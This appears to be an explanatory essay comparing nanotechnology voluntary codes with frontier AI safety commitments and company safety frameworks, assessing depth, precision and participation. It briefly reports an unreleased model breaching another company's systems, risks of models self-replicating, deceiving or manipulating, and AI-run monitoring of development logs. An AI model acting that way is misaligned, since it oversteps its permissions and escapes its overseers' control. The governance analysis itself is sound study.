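# Lessons from nanotechnology voluntary codes for frontier AI safety commitments

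## Soft law, nanomaterials and frontier AI: what is being compared

Between about 2006 and 2012, governments and companies in Europe and the United States tried to manage the risks of engineered nanomaterials mainly through voluntary reporting schemes and codes of conduct. These materials have structures less than about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. Since 2023, developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have made voluntary safety commitments with a similar legal status. The latest is an accord that President Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026. The main reason for comparing the two is that the nanotechnology programmes have a much longer record.

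### Soft law and binding rules

Both sets of promises are soft law, meaning instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019), the source of this definition, includes codes of conduct, private standards, professional guidelines and voluntary programmes. Hard law consists of binding statutes and regulations that government can enforce, for instance through fines or court orders. Marchant points out that other parties can still apply pressure where a regulator cannot. An insurer may make a risk-management programme a condition of cover, and an agency that polices deceptive business practices may pursue a company over its public promises.

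As *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) explains, an instrument can be soft because its drafters chose the language of recommendation or because they lack the power to make law, as the UN General Assembly and most private associations do. The Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program (NMSP), a voluntary reporting scheme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened in January 2008, was soft by choice. The EPA already had statutory powers to gather information from chemical makers, but it kept them in reserve and invited participation instead. Its launch notice, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), acknowledged that several commenters wanted the agency to concentrate on regulations instead.

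Abbott and colleagues treat the difference between soft and hard law as a matter of degree. Their scale runs from enforceable law through soft law to political and social undertakings, and ends at no obligation at all. Soft law covers a wide range of this scale. The National Environmental Performance Track, a former EPA scheme, looked fairly lawlike because it gave firms fewer inspections and quicker permits in return for environmental commitments. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme, also looks fairly lawlike because it includes outside monitoring and firms must join it to belong to the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. A vague code with no such incentives or monitoring is much further from enforceable law.

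The 2026 accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, falls towards the lower end of soft law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Its terms, which include outside audits, are still more definite than a bare political promise. The accord illustrates a point that Abbott and colleagues concede, that soft law has no clear boundary at either end.

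### Engineered nanomaterials

An engineered nanomaterial is a manufactured material with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Its properties can differ from those of the same substance in bulk. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a British review by the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, gives the examples of surface coatings, which are nanoscale in one dimension, wires and tubes, which are nanoscale in two, and particles, which are nanoscale in all three.

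Gold and carbon behave differently in very small pieces for two reasons. The first is that smaller pieces have more surface relative to their volume, and many chemical reactions take place at surfaces. A solid cube one centimetre on a side has six square centimetres of surface. Cut into cubes ten nanometres on a side, it has 600 square metres, with the same weight and chemical formula. The Australian Academy of Science calls very small particles "staggeringly reactive" for this reason. The second is quantum mechanics, whose effects are negligible in a lump of metal but can dominate in a particle a few nanometres wide. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *What Is So Special about “Nano”?* explains that size then helps to set properties such as melting point, electrical conductivity and colour. Nanoscale gold, for example, looks red or purple depending on the size of the particles.

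Manufacturers value these effects because they can make materials stronger or better at conducting heat and electricity. The same effects made regulation harder, because safety data on a bulk substance may not hold for its nanoscale form, yet chemicals law tends to classify substances by composition. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a manufacturer must notify EPA before making a chemical that is not on the agency's inventory. Some commenters urged EPA to consider physical characteristics when deciding whether a nanoscale material was new. The agency kept its existing approach, so a nanoscale version of a chemical already on the inventory could count as an existing chemical.

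Around 2005 nobody had the data to settle how much this mattered. In July 2004 the British review had called for immediate research into the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, which the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) page describes as one small area of the field. Two years later Defra (2006), the UK's environment ministry, still saw "very little evidence" from which to judge the risks, so it could not tell how far existing controls covered the materials. Test methods were part of the problem, as respondents to a Defra consultation warned that many of the appropriate measuring techniques did not yet exist and many of those in use were not standardised. There was also no settled definition of a nanomaterial. Defra chose an upper limit of 200 nanometres for its own reporting scheme, twice the usual figure, after one respondent argued that novel effects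 could occur even at 1,000.

Because of this shortage, Defra lacked the evidence to justify mandatory reporting, so it decided to ask companies to volunteer that evidence. Some of the 37 respondents wanted a mandatory scheme from the outset, so that the companies reporting would be representative. Civil society groups went further and wanted no release of free nanomaterials into the environment until procedures existed for assessing the risk. Defra answered that regulation needs an evidence base first, and promised to act as fast as possible if two years of reporting showed a need for more controls. That answer is reasonable, but it lets the companies that hold the data partly determine when any rule is made.

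### Frontier AI, safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, whereas other models do a single job, such as reading X-rays. Nanomaterials have at least a rough size range, but a model can leave the frontier simply because better ones appear. The US government obtained its first set of commitments in July 2023. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitments that concerned particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. It listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the existing models that a new one had to surpass to be covered.

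The same document lists the dangers that companies agreed to test for. A model might make biological or chemical weapons easier to develop, or help an attacker find and exploit software flaws. It might gain control of physical systems or copy itself. The companies also agreed to look for social harms such as bias and discrimination.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches set limits. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, or Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish such frameworks. The commitments also ask each company to state the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable without further protection (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Many of these are capability thresholds, levels of dangerous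 ability at which the framework requires added safeguards or a halt.

Suppose a company sets a threshold at the point where a model could give an untrained person real help towards a biological weapon. (The UK government named biological and chemical weapons when 27 nations agreed at the Seoul summit to work on shared thresholds.) The company tests each new model before release, and perhaps during training, to see how close it comes. If the model reaches the threshold, the company's own policy requires it to add protections, such as training the model to refuse such requests or tightening security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. If no available protection brings the risk back down, the policy calls for the company to stop developing or releasing the model.

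All of this depends on tests that can detect dangerous abilities. The 2023 White House text described evaluating models' safety and capabilities as an open area of scientific inquiry. Respondents had told Defra something similar about measuring nanoparticles.

### The pacing problem

Marchant uses the term "pacing problem" for the inability of traditional regulation to keep up with a fast-moving technology. A legislature or agency has to draft a rule, consult on it and often defend it, and the technology may have changed by the time the rule takes effect. Soft law avoids most of that procedure, because any organisation can adopt a code and revise it the next year. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant make this case for AI in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Abbott and colleagues earlier made much the same case for nanotechnology, where products were moving quickly from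 simple nanoparticles to more complex and active materials.

In a recent example, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters on the day of the 2026 accord that technological advance had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. Duball reports that he also said consensus had proved elusive, which is a different obstacle.

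Speed has never been the only argument for voluntary measures. In 2006 the British government justified voluntary reporting more by how little was known than by the need to act quickly. For AI, Marchant adds that the technology cuts across industries and agencies, that many of its risks fall outside any existing regulator's remit, and that governments are reluctant to impede innovation while other countries compete. Trump's position in 2026 rested mostly on innovation and competition. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote him on the day of the signing as promising never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and he spoke of a race with China that would have one winner. On those grounds, a government might decline to regulate even if it could write good rules quickly.

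The pacing problem explains why soft law tends to arrive first, but it gives no reason to think that soft law works. Marchant himself calls soft law second best. He says that responsible firms comply while others stay away, that the language is often too vague to measure compliance, and that some companies use codes to appear to be addressing a problem when they are not.

Soft law has spread widely in both fields. Abbott and colleagues described eleven soft law mechanisms for nanotechnology in 2012. Gutierrez and Marchant counted 634 AI programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90 per cent of them from 2017 onwards. They found public mention of any means of enforcement or implementation in only about 30 per cent. The frontier commitments came later and are a small share of AI soft law, but they cover the models that carry the gravest risks.

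### Two timelines

| Nanotechnology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| September 2006: UK Voluntary Reporting Scheme | July 2023: White House commitments |
| 2007: Nano Risk Framework | From 2023: individual companies' safety frameworks |
| January 2008: NMSP | May 2024: Seoul commitments |
| February 2008: EU code of conduct for research | September 2026: the 2026 accord |

The nanotechnology column mixes several kinds of instrument. In the UK scheme and the NMSP, a government asked companies and others for data on what they were making. Nanowerk's *UK launches reporting scheme to address nanotechnology uncertainties* (2006) covered the launch of the UK scheme. The Nano Risk Framework was a private procedure for evaluating a new material, which the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense wrote together. The European Commission drafted the research code and addressed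 it first to member states, which were to encourage researchers to follow it.

In AI, the companies themselves made the promises, usually with a government as host. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the seven that joined in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Seoul commitments began with sixteen organisations, including some from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The six companies in the 2026 accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

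Governments in both fields indicated that law might later replace the voluntary measures. Defra's scheme was to run for two years while the ministry gathered evidence to decide on the right controls. The companies that signed in July 2023 intended their commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and the White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations. The signatories of the 2026 accord were more tentative, saying that it may make sense, over time, to turn its steps into laws and regulations.

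Scholars have also drawn this comparison before. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, co-wrote the 2012 survey of nanotechnology programmes, wrote the 2019 paper on AI, and worked with Gutierrez on the database of AI soft law. In the 2019 paper, he points to insurers that had required nanotechnology firms to have risk-management programmes as a precedent for AI. This continuity has given the two literatures a useful shared vocabulary, but it is weak evidence that the cases are alike, because scholars who apply the same concepts to both fields will tend to notice what fits.

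Whether the nanotechnology record holds lessons for AI depends on several questions. In each case, how much did companies promise beyond what they were already doing? Which companies took part, and what share of the materials or models did they account for? Did anyone check whether companies kept their promises, and how much of what they disclosed became public? Why would a firm keep a promise that no one can enforce? Some voluntary terms later became binding rules, but it is unclear whether the voluntary stage sped up or delayed those rules. Finally, how many of the apparent lessons still apply, given the differences between a jar of carbon nanotubes and a model that thousands of businesses use at once?

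## How demanding the promises are

The depth of a commitment is how much it requires a company to change what it would otherwise do. If every carbon nanotube factory already gives its workers masks, they will all comply with a code that requires masks, but the code won't protect workers any further. Abbott and colleagues argue in their 2012 survey that norms do little about the underlying problem if they don't significantly constrain behaviour, however many firms comply.

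A promise can be precise without being demanding. It is precise if an outsider could tell whether the company had broken it. A promise to publish a report every March is precise but may take almost no effort to keep. A promise to prevent all harm to the public would be very demanding if taken literally, but nobody could say at what point a company had failed to keep it. Vague wording also makes it hard to judge how demanding a promise is, because each company can choose the reading that suits it.

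Scope is the range of issues and actors that a promise covers. Guidelines from the Foresight Institute, an American think tank, had a narrow scope because they dealt almost entirely with self-replicating nanoscale machines, which do not exist. The Responsible NanoCode, a British code for business, had a broader scope and covered research, manufacturing and retail. A reader can judge scope and precision from the text alone. Depth is harder to judge because it depends on what the company would have done without the promise, which outsiders rarely know.

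### Eleven nanotechnology mechanisms

The eleven mechanisms in the survey had little in common beyond being voluntary. They included the NMSP, the EU research code, technical standards, a wiki of good workplace practice and a consortium of companies that make carbon nanomaterials. Abbott and colleagues sorted them using a "governance triangle" that Abbott had devised with Duncan Snidal. Its corners stand for the state, firms and civil society organisations, and each mechanism sits closer to the groups that did more to create and run it.

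The EU code sits near the state corner because the European Commission wrote and maintained it. The NMSP is also in the state's zone but closer to the firms, because it depended on their data. The Nano Risk Framework, a joint effort, lies on the side between firms and civil society. The Responsible NanoCode is in the middle. The positions are only estimates, but they show that nearly half the mechanisms were collaborations and that most lay nearer to business. Abbott and colleagues attribute this to companies having more money, expertise and organisation.

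The EU code was among the vaguest in the survey even though a public body drafted it, so the survey gives little support to the idea that the texts most influenced by firms are the weakest. Abbott and colleagues argue that the choice of participants matters in other ways. A mixed group can pool its expertise and is more credible to outsiders, but it has more trouble agreeing on norms.

The last part of the survey covers two further design choices, the scope and depth of the norms and how much of the regulatory process a mechanism covers. Abbott and colleagues divide that process into five tasks: setting the agenda, negotiating standards, promoting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and enforcing the standards or at least rewarding those who meet them. All eleven mechanisms had worked on the agenda, and several had produced norms. DuPont and Environmental Defense gave training sessions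 on their framework, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research institute with no regulatory power, advised employers. Most of the others did little or nothing to help firms apply their norms. None made significant provision for monitoring or offered strong incentives to comply.

Abbott and colleagues also judged many of the commitments shallow. They worked mainly from documents and from what participants said at a 2011 conference, so their survey is better evidence of what firms were asked to do than of what they did in response. The promises in three of the texts fall short in different ways.

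### Three nanotechnology codes

The EU research code of February 2008 has seven principles: meaning, sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. Under "meaning", research should be comprehensible to the public and serve the well-being of individuals and society. Under "sustainability", it should be safe and ethical and contribute to sustainable development. Few researchers would object to these principles or be able to name an experiment that they rule out.

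The Commission came to a similar view after consulting the people who were meant to use the code. It concluded that few of them knew about the code and that its principles were too general to implement easily. It then paid for a project to develop practical aids, including a "CodeMeter" that organisations could use to check their own compliance. The Commission had also planned to revise the code every two years, but by February 2012 it had never revised it.

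The Responsible NanoCode came out in Britain in the same year. Its founders were the Royal Society, the fund manager Insight Investment, a trade association and a government-backed network. It too has seven principles:

- accountability of the company's board
- involvement of stakeholders
- workers' health and safety
- risks to public health, safety and the environment
- wider social, environmental, health and ethical implications
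- engagement with business partners
- transparency and disclosure

Firms were to apply the NanoCode's principles on a "comply or explain" basis, so a company that departed from one had to explain why. This can work well when everyone knows what counts as compliance. The NanoCode had examples of good practice under each principle but no specific standards that an auditor could check a firm against, so a firm could nearly always say it complied. The founders hoped that indicators of compliance would follow, but money ran short in the recession, partly because the project refused funds from companies with a commercial interest in nanotechnology, and the code languished.

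The Nano Risk Framework, which DuPont and Environmental Defense completed in 2007, is far more concrete. It takes a company through six steps:

1. Describe the material and its intended use.
2. Profile its life cycle, from manufacture to disposal.
3. Evaluate the risks.
4. Assess the ways of managing them.
5. Decide what to do, document the decision and act on it.
6. Review the decision and adapt it as information arrives.

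A manager could follow these instructions, and an outsider with access to the paperwork could see whether a step was missing. The framework included a template for sharing the results, and DuPont tried the process on three nanomaterials and published the records. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) based a 2011 standard on the framework. Some critics thought the framework was too burdensome for small firms, which suggests that it required work those firms were not already doing.

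But the framework prescribed a procedure without setting an acceptable level of risk. Abbott and colleagues note that management systems generally let each firm choose its own target and then help the firm reach it. The framework advised companies to base decisions about controls on existing health and safety standards, which was of limited use for materials that had hardly any. Two companies could follow all six of the framework's steps for the same nanotube, and one might sell it while the other withdrew it. By 2011 people had downloaded the framework about 10,000 times, but there was little public information on whether it had changed anyone's decisions.

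### What AI developers promised at Seoul and in their own frameworks

On paper, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 go further than any of these three texts. Under the text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, a company that has set thresholds for intolerable risk must also explain how it will keep risks below them, and keep developing or deploying a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk is low enough. "In the extreme", companies commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. This is a demanding promise for a business that depends on releasing models. The nearest equivalent in nanotechnology would have been a promise by DuPont to abandon any material that exceeded a stated level of risk.

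How much the promise demands depends on where the threshold lies, and each company sets its own. The commitments limit that freedom: companies should take advice from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The NanoCode had no such requirement. But the company itself assesses the remaining risk, and the commitments allow companies' approaches to change as the science develops, provided that they publish their reasons. This allowance covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise to halt, so a company could apparently weaken even that promise and still comply by explaining why.

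The details are in the companies' own safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that developers had published by December 2025 and identifies nine common elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
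| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| Provision for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company reserved the right to revise its framework, but only eight said when they would stop developing a model. Only six had conditions for halting both development and deployment, while Amazon, Naver and xAI had them only for deployment. The counts also make some frameworks look more demanding than they are, because METR records whether an element is present, not how much it requires. For instance, xAI's framework includes quantitative thresholds but introduces them as measures that the company "may utilize".

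The wording of the thresholds also varies. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This specifies who receives the help and the baseline for comparison, but leaves "meaningful" undefined. Google DeepMind's threshold for similar weapons refers to extra expected harm "at severe scale" in certain reference scenarios, so an outsider would need to know those scenarios to check whether a model had reached it. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, because methods of assessing risk are still immature.

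### A capability threshold beside a NanoCode principle

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI research that has already been tested in practice. The policy took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The fear is that models able to do most of this research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress is running at double its former rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

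The policy explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains increase the effective scale of AI training ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), since growth compounds. The baseline is the fastest rate of progress that Anthropic has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

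Under the corresponding NanoCode principle, each organisation shall carry out "thorough risk assessments" and minimise any potential risks to public health, safety or the environment. One company might spend a week reading published studies of its material, and another might spend two years exposing rats to it. Each could call its assessment thorough, and the code provides no way to dispute either claim.

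Anthropic's threshold is precise enough for people to dispute whether it has been met, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated from the company's own figures that the factor was 1.97. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

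The threshold is less precise where it relies on expectations. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling for the threshold to apply. Including expectations makes the rule more protective, because a measured trend appears only after the research behind it is finished. It also makes the rule harder to check, since the company has not published the forecasts it relied on. An outsider with confidential access could dispute the factor of 1.97, but the public cannot test the November decision.

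Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to substantial work. It plans to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, run ambitious research projects on security, examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and publish reports on all this with outside review. The work is expensive, and a company with no interest in safety would probably not do most of it, but none of it obliges Anthropic to stop developing AI. The policy also sets out more demanding measures for the same threshold, including a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends those measures to the whole industry but states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

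Read literally, the NanoCode principle demands more than Anthropic's threshold, because minimising every potential risk could require a firm to give up a product. But no firm had to read the principle that way, whereas Anthropic's threshold leaves the company much less room to pretend that it has kept its promise.

### How three companies revised their frameworks

Anthropic's commitments used to be simpler. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. Even then, the company was loosening some details. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define its tests for the next level of danger before reaching the current one, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders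 from the attackers that its security standard had to stop, because it thought misuse of biological and chemical knowledge was more likely to come from many users getting round a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced the central commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be less safe. The company conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that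 the risk is contained. That promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.

Other parts became firmer. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and disclose the existence of each redaction. It also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, though some are more exact than anything in the nanotechnology codes. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could find ways round its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with several months of outsiders' results.

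Opinions of the rewrite differ. In a critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says it abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence from inside the company, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding than it was. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. GovAI seems right about honesty. Its position also implies that the old promise was less demanding than it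 looked, since a promise that the company would drop under pressure was never going to constrain it much.

OpenAI had made a comparable change a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that, before April 2025, the company had said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk". Under the revised framework, it may release a model that reaches the "High" threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI thus replaced a fixed limit with a judgement about whether safeguards are good enough. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), however, presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements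 for what counts as sufficiently minimising them.

By 2026, laws also covered some of this material. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, and kept its own framework for, among other things, practices that go beyond the law. This affects how to measure a framework's depth, because a voluntary promise adds nothing once a statute requires the same safeguard. A framework can therefore become shallower even if its text stays the same.

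In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, called Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Pausing a run of that size is a real sacrifice, and it fits the promise to require safeguards during development. Outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold or the embarrassment of the breach did more to bring about the pause.

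Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly made its framework more demanding. The February 2025 version covered misuse and deceptive behaviour by models, and, according to METR's comparison, the September version added harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had sharpened its definitions so that the most serious threats would receive the strictest treatment. In April 2026 it added a lower tier of thresholds, so that assessment and safeguards begin before a model reaches a critical level. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, including criminals. Anthropic had narrowed its security standard on insiders eleven months earlier, though the two standards are not directly comparable.

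A company can also do more than its framework requires. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up. Its policy lists particular competitive situations, and outside them Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" such a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic was willing in November, and the pause is a greater sacrifice than anything on the list for automated research, but the policy would not stop the company from ending it the next day.

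### Whether precise promises are wise

Vague commitments can reasonably be defended on the grounds that nobody knows enough to be exact. A numerical limit set too early may rule out harmless work, or miss a danger and leave people falsely reassured.

Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. Its first policy, in 2023, treated an early ability of models to copy themselves and adapt as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later the company decided that this level of ability did not justify them, and made it a prompt for further tests instead. The 2023 policy also required a full round of testing every three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed its staff towards frequent tests rather than better ones. It now calls detailed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". The company has also had to revise its threshold for automated research repeatedly. In July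 2026 it amended the threshold to exclude cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress does not accelerate, and said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The precise terms did, however, make it possible to identify specific lapses. In an October 2024 review that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The company could report even this short delay only because its policy had set a testing interval, whereas the NanoCode's commitment to minimise risk set no deadline that a signatory could miss. Anthropic responded partly by improving how it tracked compliance and partly by lengthening the interval to six months. The longer interval is open to suspicion, since a company could keep its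 record clean by relaxing each rule it breaks. Anthropic did at least give its reason publicly, so readers could judge it.

Vague wording did not keep the nanotechnology codes up to date either. The EU code was general enough to still apply after almost any discovery, yet the Commission missed its own schedule for revising it. NIOSH had the same poor evidence, but it recommended exposure limits for particular materials, such as carbon nanotubes and titanium dioxide, and updated its general guide to workplace safety within four years. Its limits were voluntary, and better data might have shown them to be wrong, but an employer could measure the air in a workshop and compare the result with the limit. NIOSH had no product to sell, and its task was easier than an AI developer's because it dealt with one substance at a time and with a quantity that instruments can measure.

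Uncertainty is therefore a better reason for leaving some promises vague than others. A developer may not know which test will reveal that a model can help to make a weapon, so it would be unwise to fix the test years ahead. But it can still say what it will do once it concludes that the model has that ability. Recent revisions, at least Anthropic's, have tended to make reporting schedules exact while leaving the decision to halt to the company's judgement. This resembles the Nano Risk Framework, which set out careful steps but no level of risk at which a company had to stop. Anthropic attributes its reluctance to commit to halting mainly to what its competitors might do, and uncertainty about the science does not explain it.

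## Who takes part and who stays out

Even a demanding promise doesn't bind companies that never make it. The number of participants in a voluntary programme is the easiest figure to publish, but it is of little use without the participation rate and coverage. The participation rate is the share of eligible companies that join, and coverage is the share of the relevant activity (materials, models or computing power) that falls under the programme. Suppose two companies make 90 per cent of the world's carbon nanotubes and thirty others make the rest. If only the two large companies join a scheme, its participation rate is about 6 per cent but its coverage is 90 per cent. A scheme joined only by the thirty smaller companies has a participation rate of about 94 per cent and covers 10 per cent of production.

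### The Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program

EPA spent more than two years designing the NMSP. An advisory committee recommended a voluntary programme in November 2005 and listed the rate of participation first among its measures of success. The committee thought high participation would give the public more assurance that companies were managing nanomaterials responsibly.

The programme that opened in January 2008 had two parts. In the basic part, a company sent EPA what it already knew about a material, including its properties, uses and hazards, workers' exposure to it, and the precautions in place. It did not have to run new tests, and it could leave blank any part of the form it could not fill in. EPA wanted these submissions within six months. In the in-depth part, a company or group of companies would agree a plan with EPA to produce new data on a representative material, for example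 by testing its toxicity or measuring how much of it escaped during manufacture.

According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), officials approached over 150 companies and 11 trade associations by letter, by phone and in person, and promoted the programme at more than 30 conferences and meetings. At the six-month deadline, 16 companies and associations had reported on 91 materials. By 8 December 2008, 29 participants had reported on 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to report. The in-depth part of the programme had only four participants. A later count of the basic part found 31 participants and 132 materials, so the basic part hardly grew after its first year.

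The 29 participants included some of the largest chemical companies, such as BASF, Dow and DuPont. But about half of the 123 materials came from a single supplier, Strem Chemicals, which reported some twenty forms of gold nanoparticle. The other 28 participants reported about two materials each on average.

EPA had expected far more companies to take part. Its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* (2007), a document that estimates how much paperwork a government survey will create, forecast 180 participants. EPA started from a National Science Foundation estimate of 1,455 nanotechnology companies worldwide, of which 42 per cent made or used nanoscale materials. It divided the resulting 600 or so firms into 120 large and 480 small, and assumed that half of the large firms (60) and a quarter of the small ones (120) would volunteer. It expected a higher rate among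 large firms because they had more staff and knew the chemicals rules better. Counting two materials from each large participant and one from each small one, EPA expected 240 submissions over three years, including 144 in the first.

The 29 participants were 16 per cent of the 180 that EPA forecast and just under 5 per cent of the 600 firms. Yet the 123 materials they submitted were 85 per cent of the first-year forecast, because one supplier submitted enough to make up for dozens of missing companies. The number of submissions alone therefore made the programme look nearly on target.

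One commenter had warned that the forecast might be too high, and EPA conceded that it could be. The count of 600 firms was worldwide and included some that made drugs, cosmetics or other products outside the chemicals law. The participation rate among eligible American firms was therefore probably higher than 5 per cent, though nobody knew how many such firms there were.

### How much of the market the NMSP covered

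There was no comprehensive list of the nanomaterials on sale in the United States, so EPA estimated coverage by combining two imperfect ones, a catalogue of materials from the news site Nanowerk and an inventory of consumer products from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. It compared these with what companies had reported by September 2008.

| What to count | Reported to the NMSP |
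|---|---|
| Materials that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had chosen for safety testing | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Existing chemicals probably on sale in nanoscale form | 28 of 91 (31%) |
| The same chemicals, if the company reported commercial production | 15 of 91 (16%) |
| Individual nanoscale materials probably on sale | about 10% |

The results differ so much partly because one chemical can exist as many materials. Titanium dioxide particles with the same crystal structure count as one chemical whether they are 10 or 20 nanometres wide, but EPA treated the two sizes as separate materials. A company that reported only one size therefore covered the chemical but not the other size.

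The most familiar finding is that companies had left about 90 per cent of the materials unreported. This is a rough estimate. Both databases relied on unverified claims from suppliers and manufacturers, the Nanowerk catalogue did not separate commercial materials from those for research, and EPA counted foreign suppliers because their products might be available for import. The Environmental Defense Fund, the campaign group that had written the Nano Risk Framework with DuPont, put the number reported at 123 out of more than 1,800 materials, or about 7 per cent.

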